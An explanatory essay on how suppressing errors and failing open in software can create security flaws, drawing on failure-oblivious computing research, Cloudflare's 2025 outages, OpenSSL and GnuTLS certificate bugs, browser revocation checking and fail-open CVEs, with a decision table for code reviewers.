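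OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, ranks a new category, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", tenth in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). The category groups 24 CWE entries on improper error handling, logical errors, failing open and related problems. Secure Code Warrior, a training company, paraphrases OWASP's definition in *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) as covering applications that do not prevent an unusual situation, do not notice it, or respond badly to it. Error suppression makes a problem harder to notice, and failing open is a bad response.

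The new category is weaker evidence about failing open than its place on the list suggests. OWASP collected test results for over 2.8 million applications, ranked 12 categories by these data, and had practitioners choose two of the final ten in a survey. Its comments suggest that the practitioners chose software supply chains and security logging, so the new category was probably included because of the data. But OWASP's introduction gives a prevalence figure for broken access control (3.73% of applications on average) and none for the new category. The category also combines failing open with other error-handling mistakes, so even a prevalence figure would not show how often applications fail open.

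Reviewers also should not use the category to label a particular bug, because MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* prohibits this and a specific entry such as CWE-636 is more informative.

### The case for continuing

*Technical Perspective*, an essay on automatic repair in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that stopping a program at every error suits developers better than users, though many programmers believe a program should always stop. Stopping close to the error makes the fault easier to find, but a user may need the program's other functions and can often see whether the result is acceptable, for example when editing a picture.

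The essay also points out that stopping can be dangerous when software controls a physical process. Its example is the European rocket Ariane 5, which had no safe way to stop in flight. The rocket broke up on its first flight in 1996 after its navigation computers shut down because a number was too large to convert.

#### Failure-oblivious computing

In 2004, Rinard, Cadar and colleagues took the idea of continuing after a failure much further in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*. They worked on programs in C, which does not check whether a program writes past the end of a buffer. An attacker can exploit this by sending an overlong input that overwrites neighbouring memory, and may then be able to run their own code.

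The researchers built a compiler that adds a check to memory accesses. If the program tries to write outside a block of memory, the added code discards the write. If it tries to read outside a block, the added code supplies an invented value. In both cases, the program continues with the next instruction. The invented values run through the small integers, with zero and one appearing most often. The researchers chose this sequence because one program searched past the end of a buffer for a slash and would have searched forever if it never received one.

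They compiled five widely used programs in three ways: with an ordinary compiler, with a compiler that stops the program at the first memory error, and with their own. All five had known memory errors, most of which attackers could exploit. The ordinary versions corrupted their memory. The other two behaved as follows:

| Program | What triggers the error | Version that stops | Version that continues |
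|---|---|---|---|
| Pine (mail reader) | A sender field with many special characters | Exits while loading the mailbox | Shortens the sender in the message list and shows it in full in the message |
| Apache (web server) | An address that a complex rewriting rule splits into more than ten parts | The process serving the request exits and Apache starts another | Handles the request correctly |
| Sendmail (mail server) | A specially written mail address | Exits at start-up because of a different memory error | Rejects the address |
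| Midnight Commander (file manager) | An archive with several symbolic links | Exits | Displays the links as broken |
| Mutt (mail reader) | A folder name that grows when Mutt converts it | Exits before the user sees anything | Learns from the mail server that the folder does not exist, and carries on |

If the mail program Pine stops when a message's sender field triggers an error, anybody can lock a user out of all his mail by sending him one such message. Restarting doesn't help because the message is still in the mailbox. The user has to remove the sender field with another program before Pine will work again.

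Restarting worked better for Apache than for the other programs, because Apache handles requests in separate processes and replaces any that exit. Even so, when the researchers flooded it with malicious requests, the version that continued after an error served ordinary visitors about 5.7 times as fast as the version that stopped. They also ran the continuing version on their project's website for nine months, attacking it periodically, and saw nothing unusual.

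The added checks slowed individual operations by a factor of 1.03 to 8.1, but the delays in the interactive programs were too short to notice.

These results depend on what happened after the discarded write. Sendmail went on to its ordinary length check, which rejected the address, and Midnight Commander and Mutt reached error handling that their programmers had written. Continuing past the memory error therefore led these programs to a refusal, whereas Patch A has the opposite effect. None of the five errors was in access-control code, so the experiment does not support continuing past a failed access check.

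Rinard and colleagues raise several objections to their own technique. A program that continues after a memory error may take a path its programmers never considered. An invented value may also spread through later calculations, so they think the technique is unsuitable for much numerical software. They expect it to work best on servers, where an error in one request seldom affects the next. They also warn that developers may become less careful if they know the compiler will compensate for their errors.

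The compiler can log each error, but the researchers acknowledge that "hiding errors is one of the primary goals of this research". Their method hides the error unless somebody reads the log, leaves the defect in place, and closes the security hole the defect caused.

#### Recovery shepherding

Ten years later, Long, Sidiroglou-Douskos and Rinard addressed the worry that invented values might spread in *Automatic Runtime Error Repair and Containment via Recovery Shepherding*. Their system, RCV, handles crashes caused by dividing by zero or using a null pointer. It returns zero for the division or for a read through a null pointer, discards writes through a null pointer, and skips calls through one.

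RCV then tracks every value that the invented zero influences. It blocks the program from writing to files or sending most kinds of message to other programs until the program has overwritten or released all of those values. After that, RCV detaches and the program runs normally again. Programs run about 80 times slower while RCV is tracking them, but the longest measured recovery took 44 seconds.

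The researchers tested RCV on 18 publicly reported errors in seven applications, including the browser Chromium, the office suite LibreOffice and the PHP interpreter. With RCV, the applications survived 17 of the 18. The researchers then read the source code to compare how each application would behave on all inputs with RCV and with a developer's patch. In 11 cases the results were the same, apart from the wording of error messages. In three they differed but were both acceptable, and in another three they differed in ways that might matter. The source code was not available for the remaining error.

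This is better than one might expect from inserting zeros, and the researchers give a convincing reason. All seven applications process their input in separate units, such as web pages, e-mails or network packets. In 14 cases, RCV's zeros made the program skip the faulty unit. The developers' patches also skipped the unit in 12 cases, correctly, because it was malformed or the program had run out of memory.

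The exceptions show where an invented value does harm. PHP's function `strtotime` converts text such as "next Monday" to a date, stored as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. When the function ran out of memory, the patched version returned "false", which means the conversion failed. RCV's version returned zero, which means midnight on 1 January 1970. A program could take that for a real date and conclude, for example, that a subscription had expired decades ago. The researchers still counted this among the 17 survivals. They also ran this test without RCV's tracking and blocking because it left too little memory for them.

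Blocking output can also hide an error. When a GIMP image plug-in failed, RCV stopped the plug-in's error message from reaching the main program. The user could see the message only after the researchers turned the blocking off.

RCV failed on an error in Wireshark, a network analysis program, because the program continued past the error and then hit an assertion, an internal check that stops the program when an assumption proves false. After the researchers disabled assertions and told the system to ignore invalid attempts to release memory, Wireshark continued and processed packets that the developers' version would have skipped. The researchers call this more robust, but the program was working with data it had misread, and someone relying on the analysis might well prefer the developers' error message.

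The 18 cases are also a narrow sample. They cover two simple kinds of crash, and the researchers included only errors that had a published input and that they could reproduce. Making up a zero is risky in a security check because many C functions return zero to mean success. If a program called its permission check through a null pointer, RCV would skip the check and return a result that the program might treat as a pass. *Automatic Runtime Recovery via Error Handler Synthesis* (Gu, Sun and colleagues) describes a way to avoid some of this guesswork by sending unexpected errors to the error handling that a program already has.

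### How two small errors stopped Cloudflare's traffic

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors, delivering pages, blocking attacks and estimating whether a visitor is a bot. In late 2025 the company had two outages that show the harm code can cause by stopping when something fails.

The outage of 18 November began with a change to database permissions. According to Cloudflare (2025), it unfolded in four steps:

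1. After the change, a query that lists the traits used to recognise bots returned duplicates, because it did not specify which database to read.
2. The list normally had about 60 entries and now had more than 200. Cloudflare's systems automatically sent it to every server.
3. The bot module had a limit of 200 entries. The code that checked the limit returned an error, and a call to `unwrap()`, which in Rust takes the value out of a `Result` and crashes if it finds an error, stopped the program.
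4. Cloudflare's new proxy, the program through which every request passes, returned error pages for all traffic that depended on the bot module.

Some customers were still on an older proxy, which didn't crash on the same list but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that ignored the score were unaffected, while those that used it to block bots also turned away large numbers of real people. On those sites, substituting a default of zero made the system fail closed. Whether a default value lets requests through or blocks them depends on the code that receives it, so a reviewer has to read that code as well.

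Most users also could not log in to applications protected by Cloudflare Access. They saw an error page instead of the application, which is the right response from an access check. The login page for Cloudflare's own dashboard uses Turnstile, a Cloudflare service that tells people from bots, and Turnstile was down. This was more awkward, because customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings when they most needed to.

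A crash shows that something is wrong but not always what, and this one also took a while to diagnose. The database produced a new list every five minutes, and at first only some of the lists were faulty, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack. Core traffic was largely back to normal about three hours after the outage began, although a later Cloudflare post puts the outage at two hours and ten minutes.

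The outage of 5 December lasted about 25 minutes and affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves. Engineers were responding to a vulnerability in React, a popular web framework, and switched off an internal testing tool that got in the way. As Cloudflare (2025) explains, the tool ran as a firewall rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The switch worked, and the older proxy skipped the rule. Later code still looked for the results:

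```lua
if rule_result.action == "execute" then
  rule_result.execute.results = ruleset_results[...]
end
```

`rule_result.execute` did not exist, so the program crashed much as `can_open` did when it read `user.role`. But here the missing value was legitimate because the rule had not run. Skipping this step for rules that are switched off would be a sound fix, but accepting missing results from any rule would be riskier, since it could hide a failure to run the rules that protect customers.

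Cloudflare says that languages with strong type systems prevent errors like the December bug, and that its new proxy, written in Rust, did not have it. That is reasonable, but the November crash happened in the new proxy. Rust makes programmers acknowledge a possible error, but they can do that by calling `unwrap()`, which doesn't handle it.

### What Cloudflare decided about failing open

After the second outage, Cloudflare promised "Fail-Open" error handling for its critical traffic systems. A system that received a corrupt file would log the error and then use a known good state or pass traffic without a bot score. Some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

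Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks later, names two places where the November error should have stopped. The code that read the list could have used tested default values, and the proxy could have let traffic pass when the bot module failed. Either would have been enough on its own, so a fix does not have to anticipate every error inside the module.

In 2026, after finishing the work, Cloudflare described a more careful rule than its original promise. A system first uses its last good configuration, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is none, the system fails open or closed, as the product team has decided for that case based on whether reduced service is better than no service. For the bot module, this means rejecting an unreadable list, keeping the old one, and letting traffic through only if the old one is missing. Cloudflare now also releases most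 configuration changes gradually, so a faulty one should affect only a small share of traffic.

It is better to decide case by case whether code should fail open or fail closed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between security and reliability, and the right balance for a bot score is different from that for a login.

Cloudflare also wrote rules that its engineers must follow and uses AI reviewers to flag violations. One rule forbids `unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts. On its own, that rule would allow `unwrap_or_default()`, which hides the error instead of crashing. Another rule goes further and requires a service to confirm that whatever it depends on is in the expected state before it processes anything.

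The outages also showed a drawback of refusing access when a check fails. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own access controls, which kept engineers from tools they needed for the repair during both incidents. It has since set up backup authorisation for 18 key services and rehearsed its use with more than 200 employees. Its customers had a similar problem. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations that had worked around Cloudflare, such as whether employees had moved their work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether anybody planned to undo the emergency changes. A check that refuses access needs a planned emergency route, because people with urgent work will otherwise find their own.

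### Four questions and a decision table

These cases suggest four questions about the part that fails.

If the code that failed is a security check, Saltzer and Schroeder's argument applies and the code should refuse the action. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to permit it.

The right response depends partly on whether an outsider can cause the failure. A check that fails open gives no protection against an attacker who can make it fail. A browser has this weakness if it accepts a website's certificate whenever it cannot find out whether the certificate has been revoked. If a stranger's e-mail can stop a whole program, as it could with the e-mail program Pine, stopping is itself a vulnerability, and the program should give up only on the faulty message.

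Whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer depends on who uses the result and whether they can see that it is wrong. A date in 1970 is worse than an error, but a shortened name in a list of messages is better than a mailbox that fails to load.

Code that responds to a failure by permitting an action or continuing with reduced function needs an alert or a failure count that somebody checks. People tend to complain when they are wrongly refused but not when they are wrongly let in, and a missing feature may go unnoticed for months.

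| Security check? | Can an outsider cause the failure? | Wrong answer worse than none? | Response | If nobody would be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | Refuse | Refuse, and add a log entry |
| Yes | No | Either | Refuse, unless the owner of what it protects has agreed in advance to permit the action | Refuse, and add a log entry |
| No | Either | Yes | End this operation with an error and keep serving other requests | End it anyway, since the error is itself a report |
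| No | Either | No | Continue with reduced function | Add a report before accepting the patch |

When a reviewer doesn't know the answer to a question, they should assume the more dangerous one. For example, it is hard to prove that no outsider can cause a failure, so a reviewer who is unsure should assume that one can. A database outage can look like an internal problem until somebody finds a slow query that any visitor can trigger.

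The table applies only where refusing or stopping is safe. That is false for a rocket, and may be false for a medical device or a door in a burning building. Designers of such systems have to work out a safe state first, and a reviewer should not accept a general rule instead.

Four examples show how the questions work in practice:

| Part that fails | Security check? | Can an outsider cause the failure? | Wrong answer worse than none? | Response |
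|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuse and log |
| Recommendation widget | No | Possibly | No | Show the page without it and count failures |
| Bot filter | Partly | Depends on the failure | Depends on the page | Use the last good data, then decide by page |
| Payment total | No | Possibly | Yes | Do not charge, and show an error |

For the access check, patch D handles both cases correctly. It denies access when the account is missing, and because it does not catch database errors, an outage still produces a server error and no document. To keep documents available during an outage, a programmer might store a copy of everybody's role. That is riskier than keeping an old list of bot traits, because an employee dismissed this morning still has access in yesterday's copy. A team that stores roles this way should keep the copy for minutes rather than days.

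A shop's recommendation widget is one of the few places where a broad catch is a good idea. If the service that suggests products fails, the shop should show the page without suggestions. The handler should cover only the call to that service, so that it cannot hide errors in the rest of the page, and the call should have a time limit. The handler should also record the error, or the widget might stay empty for weeks before anyone notices. If the same code also keeps age-restricted products from children, the shop should show nothing when that check fails.

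The bot filter is the hardest of the four. Its failure may affect all traffic, as in November, or only a single request. If the filter's data file is corrupt, visitors probably did not cause it, and for most pages it is better to let everybody in than nobody. If the filter crashes while examining one request, the sender may have written that request to crash it. Letting it through would give bots a way in, so the server should refuse the request or ask for more proof that a person sent it.

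The right choice also depends on the page. A newspaper loses little if bots can read an article for an hour. On a login page, the filter may be what stops somebody from trying thousands of stolen passwords, so the site's owner may prefer to refuse requests when it fails. This is a good reason to let customers choose, provided they do so before an outage. Requests let through without a real score should be labeled, for example as "not scored", because an invented number would look like a measurement to anyone studying the traffic later.

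A made-up number in the payment total costs somebody money. If the price of one article is missing, the shop should keep the basket, take no payment and explain the problem to the customer. Charging zero for the article makes the error harder to find, because the order looks complete and the customer has no reason to complain. If customers can cause the missing price, for instance by ordering a discontinued size, they can also get free goods on purpose. The zero default then works like a security check that fails open, even though the code never decided who was allowed to do anything.

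## Tracing a suppressed error to an attack

To find out whether a handler, a default or a new condition gives an attacker a way in, a reviewer can trace four links:

1. Who can cause the error?
2. What value or state does the program continue with?
3. What later code relies on that value or state?
4. Who learns that the error happened?

In the shop example, a customer triggers the error by ordering a discontinued size that has no price. The code substitutes zero for the missing price, the checkout adds that zero to the total, and nobody notices the error.

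The handler sits in the middle of this chain, so the reviewer has to trace it in both directions. They first work backward to list every error the handler can catch, because an attacker will pick the most useful one. With patch A, that may be a database failure, which outsiders can sometimes cause. They then follow the value forward through its callers until it determines something, such as whether to send a document, how much to charge or where to write in memory.

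The flaws documented below mostly come from ordinary code, and their advisories do not describe them as faulty bug fixes. A patch that suppresses an error can introduce the same logic into a program.

### An error that counts as success

A program that connects to a secure website receives a certificate, a signed statement that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The program checks the signature and whether the signer was authorized to issue certificates. If either check wrongly succeeds, an attacker who controls the network between them can pose as the site and read what the user sends.

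OpenSSL, a widely used library for secure connections, had such a flaw until January 2009 (CVE-2008-5077). According to OpenSSL's *Incorrect checks for malformed signatures* (2009), the library's function for checking a signature returns 1 if the signature is good, 0 if it is bad, and -1 if an error occurred. The fix, slightly shortened, changes the condition that handles the result:

```diff
-if (!EVP_VerifyFinal(&md_ctx, p, n, pkey))
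+if (EVP_VerifyFinal(&md_ctx, p, n, pkey) <= 0)
 {
     /* bad signature */
```

In C, a condition treats zero as false and every other number as true, and the exclamation mark reverses this.

| Result | Meaning | Old condition | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good signature | Accepts | Accepts |
| 0 | Bad signature | Rejects | Rejects |
| -1 | Error during the check | Accepts | Rejects |

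The old condition rejected wrong signatures but accepted malformed ones that caused an error, so a test with an ordinary wrong signature would have passed. But a malicious server supplies the signature itself, so its operator can choose which of the three results the client gets. The flaw affected clients only when the server's certificate used a DSA or ECDSA key, not an RSA key.

The same mistake appeared elsewhere. OpenSSL's patch corrects 13 conditions, including one in a command-line tool that printed "OK" for any result other than zero. Launchpad's *CVE 2008-5077*, Ubuntu's record of the flaw, also lists fixes for misuse of the signature functions in the time-synchronisation program ntp and the name server bind9.

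GnuTLS, another library for secure connections, made a similar mistake (CVE-2014-0092). Its function `check_if_ca` determines whether the issuer of a certificate had the right to issue it, and returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the function ran into an error on the way, it jumped to its last lines and returned a negative number. The caller rejected the certificate only if the result was exactly 0. Mavrogiannopoulos (2014), in *corrected return codes*, changed both sides, shown here with simplified names:

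```diff
 result = read_issuer_data(issuer);
 if (result < 0)
-    goto cleanup;    // returns the negative number
+    goto fail;       // returns 0
```

```diff
-if (check_if_ca(cert, issuer) == 0)
+if (check_if_ca(cert, issuer) != 1)
     reject(cert);
```

Either change would have been enough to reject the certificate after an error in this function. Together they also protect against a programmer who later adds another early exit and forgets to set the result to 0.

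Hoger (2014), in *CVE-2014-0092 gnutls*, explains that an attacker could exploit the flaw with a specially made certificate that no trusted authority had issued. *A Longstanding GnuTLS Certificate Validation Botch* reports that the flaw was in every version since the project began in late 2000, so it survived for more than 13 years. A code audit found it, according to the advisory quoted by Mitchell (2014) in *GnuTLS -- time to look at the diff*. Users could not have noticed the flaw in normal use, because GnuTLS accepted valid certificates and rejected ordinary invalid ones.

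Both flaws treat a check that could not be completed as if it had passed. The mistake is just as easy to make in newer languages. In JavaScript, `if (isAllowed(user))` always succeeds if `isAllowed` is asynchronous and the programmer forgets to write `await`, because the condition then tests a promise, which counts as true, instead of its result. A reviewer should check that a security condition accepts one specific success value and rejects everything else. Patches that replace an exception with a special return value such as -1 need particular care, because existing callers may treat that value as success.

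### A failure the attacker can cause

An attacker who steals a website's key can pose as the site until its certificate expires, which used to take years. The owner can ask the authority that issued the certificate to revoke it, but browsers then have to learn that it was revoked. For many years they asked the authority while connecting, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), and accepted the certificate if no answer came. Browser developers call this soft-fail, a form of failing open. Under hard-fail, a form of failing closed, the browser rejects the certificate if no answer comes.

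Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, criticised soft-fail on his blog, ImperialViolet. His post *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares it to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, which works 99% of the time but never when somebody needs it. To use a revoked certificate, an attacker first has to intercept the victim's traffic. Somebody who runs a fake wireless hotspot can do that, and so can a government that controls the cables into a country. Either can also block the browser's request to the certificate authority, and the browser then accepts the certificate.

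Langley's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) describes attackers who can intercept traffic to one website but not the browser's revocation query to the certificate authority. Such an attacker can send the browser an answer that the authority signed before the revocation, which usually stays valid for some days. Hard-fail would not stop this attacker either, since the answer would look valid. The attacker can also obtain new certificates, because authorities check ownership by sending an e-mail or looking for a special page on the site, which the attacker now controls.

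The browsers had good reasons for soft-fail, and Langley accepts them:

- Connections to the authorities sometimes fail by chance, and users would have seen these failures as broken websites.
- Many hotels and airports block all traffic until the user logs in on a secure page. They block the authority's server too, so the browser could not check the login page.
- Under hard-fail, an attacker could take down many websites by overloading one authority's server.

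He concludes that soft-fail was the only workable way to check with the authority during the connection, and that checking was therefore useless. The median successful check also took about 300 milliseconds, and each one revealed to the authority which site the user was visiting.

According to Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*, which describes the browser before its current system, Firefox showed an error if the authority's server replied that it did not know the certificate or that the browser should try again later. If the server gave no valid answer within two seconds, Firefox normally accepted the certificate. It therefore failed open when no answer arrived, the failure that an attacker on the network can most easily produce. Users could switch to hard-fail in the settings. A website's owner could also request a certificate with a marker that made Firefox refuse the connection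 unless the site itself delivered a recent answer from the authority.

Browsers have since begun to download revocation data in advance, when an attacker is less likely to be present. Chrome downloads a list of important revoked certificates. An attacker has to block every update to this list from the moment of the revocation, but needs to block an OCSP request only during the attack. Chrome's list covers about 1% of all revocations, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). Firefox now stores a compressed list of all revocations and updates it every 12 hours. From version 142, it no longer uses OCSP for certificates where the authority has checked only who controls the domain. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (2024) set 6 August 2025 as the date on which that authority would shut down its OCSP servers. Like Cloudflare's rule of keeping the last good configuration, a stored list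 lets the browser continue for a while without its data source and still reject the revoked certificates on the list.

Soft-fail can still be useful against attacks that don't otherwise require control of the victim's network connection. Langley's example is a signed program sent by e-mail. The attacker can easily send the e-mail, but must control the recipient's connection to block the revocation check, so even a check that fails open makes the attack harder.

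The same comparison helps with the Go updater described earlier, which skips its checksum when the checksum server is down. If the program downloads the update and the checksum over the same connection, anyone who can replace the update can also block the checksum, so the check protects only against accidental damage. If they come from separate servers and an attacker has broken into only the update server, the checksum still helps, because that attacker cannot block it.

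A flaw from October 2026 in the mail server hMailServer follows the same pattern. hMailServer supports DANE, a system in which a domain publishes signed records that specify which certificate its mail server should present. According to the CVE record in the GCVE database, hMailServer treated a lookup that did not complete as proof that the domain had no signed records. An attacker who could block lookups and intercept the mail could therefore read and change it. The corrected version treats an incomplete lookup as undecided and postpones delivery if it has no other verified server to use, which does little harm because e-mail can wait.

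### A default that grants rights

To prevent a server error, Patch B gives a visitor without an account the role "member". Anyone who still holds a session for a deleted account can trigger this default, including a dismissed employee or somebody who copied the session from her computer. `can_open` compares the role with the document's list, so the visitor can open any document that members can, and the log shows an ordinary visit.

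Bambuddy, a program for managing 3D printers, had a flaw close to both patch A and patch B until 2026 (CVE-2026-53459). Users can run it with or without a login, so it first reads a setting to find out whether a login is necessary. The flawed code worked roughly like this:

```python
def is_auth_enabled():
    try:
        setting = read_setting("auth_enabled")
    except Exception:
        return False
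    return setting is not None and setting.enabled
```

If the program could not read its database, the function returned "no login necessary" and every visitor had access to everything. According to vuln.today's *CWE-636* (2026), a collection of records of fail-open flaws, an outsider could cause this failure by overloading the public login page until the program could no longer open its database. During that short period, the attacker could create an administrator account that would still work after the database recovered.

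The official severity score is 9.3 out of 10. The site's own assessment is somewhat lower because the attacker has to time the attack correctly. This requirement matters less than it seems because the attacker loses nothing when an attempt fails.

Bambuddy's fix removes the broad catch. If the setting does not exist, the function still returns false, because the owner never set up a login. If reading the setting raises an exception, the program refuses the request with status 503, "Service Unavailable". The old code returned false in both cases, though only a missing setting justified it.

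Removing a handler is safe only if the surrounding code refuses the action when an exception reaches it, as Dana's document server did. The web server NGINX lets site owners write access checks in JavaScript. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18329* (2026), NGINX could let a request through if a check raised an exception while processing the request's body asynchronously, before it had explicitly refused the request. A reviewer therefore has to find out what the framework does with an exception before calling a crash safe.

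Other flaws disclosed in 2026 have the same structure. The details come from vuln.today, the GCVE database, two other databases run by CIRCL (Luxembourg's computer emergency centre), and Cybersecurity Help's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026).

| Product | What fails | How the program continues | What an attacker gains | Can the attacker cause the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
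| Moquette, which passes messages between devices | The access-control module does not load | Starts without access control | Can read and write all messages | No, it takes a configuration error |
| Craft CMS, a website editor | The database is down | Treats the site as not yet installed | Can use installer functions that reveal secrets | No |
| P4 Search, a search tool for software projects | The secret for its service account is blank | Grants the highest privilege | Can control the program and perhaps the connected server | No, it takes a configuration error |
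| free5GC, software for 5G networks | A request contains an invalid identifier | Answers "not found" but keeps running | Receives the protected data along with the error | Yes |
| OpenClaw, an AI agent program | The security scan of a plugin fails | Allows the installation | Can get an untrusted plugin installed | Not stated |

Moquette shows that a flaw can be serious even if no outsider can trigger the failure. An operator who misspells the name of the access-control module gets a server that starts normally and accepts everybody, including any attacker who finds it. With the same misspelling, the corrected version does not start, so the operator notices at once. free5GC reports the error but does not stop, so a reviewer who checks only for an error message would miss the flaw.

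CIRCL also lists a case in which the display of a 2025 Indian Scout Bobber motorcycle skips PIN entry if another electronic module is silent at startup.

The GCVE database listed 129 flaws under CWE-636 in October 2026, and vuln.today listed 53. These counts don't measure how common the problem is, because they include only flaws that somebody gave that label, and many fail-open flaws have a more general one, such as "authentication bypass".

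### A program that runs on with damaged memory

A memory error often does its damage before the program crashes. The image viewer from the earlier section reads 300 colours into a palette with room for 256. If the memory right after the palette holds the address of the function that draws the picture, the 257th colour overwrites that address. The program crashes only later, when it tries to draw the picture and jumps to an address that makes no sense.

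A patch can remove this crash by ending the loop at 256. The program then shows the wrong colours, but the address is intact. If the patch instead leaves the loop unchanged and catches the crash when the program tries to draw, the address remains overwritten, and any later code that uses it will jump to a place that the file's author chose. Random colours will cause another crash, but carefully chosen ones may let the attacker run their own code.

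The reviewer therefore has to check whether a patch prevents the bad write or only the crash that follows it. The compiler by Rinard and colleagues prevents the write, so their programs could continue safely after an overflow. A handler for the signal that the operating system sends after an invalid memory access runs too late to prevent the write. If such a handler simply returns, the C standard leaves the program's behaviour undefined, so the result can change with the compiler.

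A memory flaw in NGINX's JavaScript module, disclosed in May 2026, can crash a server process or let an attacker take it over. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-8711* (2026), a specially made request can cause an overflow in a worker process, which usually then restarts. But the attacker may be able to run code if address space layout randomization is disabled or can be bypassed. Somebody who saw only the restarts might classify the flaw as a reliability problem and accept a patch that stopped them.

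Kumushi's patch for mruby, the Ruby interpreter, leaves a different kind of bad state. The misplaced jump remains, so the interpreter still executes something no programmer wrote. Nobody has shown that an attacker could use this, but the patch removes the symptom that revealed the defect.

Languages that protect memory can still leave a program's data half-changed. Suppose the document server keeps a list of people who may not open a document, and an administrator replaces the list:

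```python
def replace_blocklist(document, names):
    try:
        document.blocked.clear()
        for name in names:
            document.blocked.add(account_named(name))
    except Exception:
        log.warning("could not update block list")
```

If the first name has a typo, `account_named` raises an exception after the old list is gone. The handler catches it, the administrator sees no error, and everybody on the old list can open the document.

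In this case, the handler can be worse than no handler. Web frameworks such as Django can undo all of a request's database changes if an exception escapes. The handler catches the exception, so the framework saves the empty list. A sound fix looks up all the accounts first and replaces the list only if every lookup succeeds.

### Crashes an attacker can repeat

Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) is a defence in which the operating system places the parts of a program at random addresses when the program starts. An attacker who has found a memory error often has to guess one of these addresses. A wrong guess normally crashes the program, so the defence depends on crashes hindering the attacker.

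Suppose there are 65,536 possible positions, roughly the number on some older 32-bit systems. A single guess has about a 0.0015% chance of success. If the program survives wrong guesses and its layout does not change, an attacker who tries one position per second can try them all in about 18 hours. If an alarm stops the attack after ten crashes, the attacker's chance is 10 in 65,536, or about 0.015%. Modern 64-bit systems have far more positions, but a program that survives wrong guesses helps an attacker there too.

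In *Enabling Client-Side Crash-Resistance to Overcome Diversification and Information Hiding* (2016), Gawlik, Kollenda and colleagues found that browsers contained code that kept running after invalid memory accesses, for example because a handler caught the error. An attacker who could already misuse the browser's memory could use such code to test one address after another without a crash, and so find data that other defences had hidden. Researchers already knew that servers which restart after a crash give an attacker more attempts, but browsers had seemed safer because a user would notice a crash and probably not return to the page thousands of times.

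A broad handler around a memory access can thus help an attacker even if the value it returns is harmless. The attacker benefits from learning whether the access failed, which the program's next actions or running time may reveal.

Restarting a crashed server process is still the right choice in most cases, but maintainers should count the restarts and get an alert when they become frequent. They should also know whether a restarted process gets a new memory layout. On many systems, a worker process copies the layout of its parent process, so every new worker has the same addresses as the one that crashed.

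### What a suppressing patch hides from defenders

Defenders learn of many attacks through errors. A patch that suppresses an error can remove this evidence even if it blocks the attack.

| Signal | What it tells defenders | What can remove it | What they see instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash report | Which input reached which line of code | Broad catch, silent crash-site guard, clamping | An ordinary file or request |
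| Log of failed checks | Who attempted what, and how often | Silent refusal, skipped validation | Nothing, or a successful visit |
| Error rate | That something changed suddenly | Default substitution, fallback | A normal or falling error rate |

Patch C blocks Dana's old session but leaves no record. If somebody stole a hundred sessions and tried them all, the server would refuse those of deleted accounts and nobody would know. With patch D, the log would contain a line for each refused session, with its session number. Many such lines within a minute would point to a theft, and the operators would need to cancel the other stolen sessions, which would still work.

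Before Patch A, a database failure produced a server error for every document, and a monitoring system would alert somebody within minutes. After the patch, the server answers every request successfully, so the error rate stays low and no alert goes out while strangers download files. The patch would probably look like a success on the team's charts from the first day, because it removed a frequent error.

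A single error warning can expose an attack on many people. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued themselves a certificate for Google's websites. Chrome rejected it because DigiNotar was not on its built-in list of authorities that could issue certificates for Google, while other browsers accepted it without warning. A user in Iran asked about Chrome's warning on a public forum, and within days browser makers had stopped trusting DigiNotar.

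The missing record also matters after someone discovers a flaw, because the owner of an affected system will want to know whether anyone exploited the flaw. If the program counted errors as successes, its records cannot show this. For example, an administrator who ran GnuTLS before 2014 could not have used an ordinary connection log to tell a forged certificate from a real one.

Logging every error in full can also hide an attack, because maintainers stop reading the log when a server writes thousands of harmless messages a day. Some developers suppress errors for this reason. It is better to count repeated errors, keep a few complete examples, and raise an alert when the count changes. The record should contain the original error and enough detail to connect related events, such as the session or the sender's address. In the earlier order-file example, the message "no orders found" would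 mislead an investigator because it describes the default, not the failure.

### When suppression does no harm

Tracing the chain will often show that a handler is safe. For example, a program can ignore the error when a temporary file it wants to delete is already gone, because an attacker who deleted the file first has gained nothing.

Suppression is also harmless to security if no later code uses the result for a decision that matters. For example, an empty recommendation widget is harmless if the error handler covers nothing else. The reviewer has to check this again when somebody finds a new use for the value, as Cloudflare's bot score of zero showed.

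A suppressed error can still lead to an attack when outsiders cannot cause it, as Moquette shows, or when it is logged, since the attacker may have finished before anybody reads the log. Both conditions reduce the risk, but whether an attack is possible depends on the third link, the code that relies on the value. Reviewers with little time should start there.

Craft CMS treated a site without a working database as not yet installed, so during a database outage, a visitor with a valid session from before the outage could reach functions meant for the person setting up the site. This default may have looked reasonable because a site without a working database is usually new.

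### Attacks traced to model-written fixes

None of these cases is a documented attack that exploited an error-suppressing fix written by a language model. The OpenSSL and GnuTLS flaws are older than such models. The published descriptions of the 2026 flaws do not establish who or what wrote the faulty code, or whether it began as a bug fix.

That is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. A CVE record can credit the people who found a flaw, but has no field for the author of the faulty code. To trace a flaw to a model, an investigator would have to search the project's history for the change that introduced it, read the reason given for that change, and work out whether an agent wrote it. Some coding agents add their name to a change, but a developer can remove it or paste a model's code into a change of their own.

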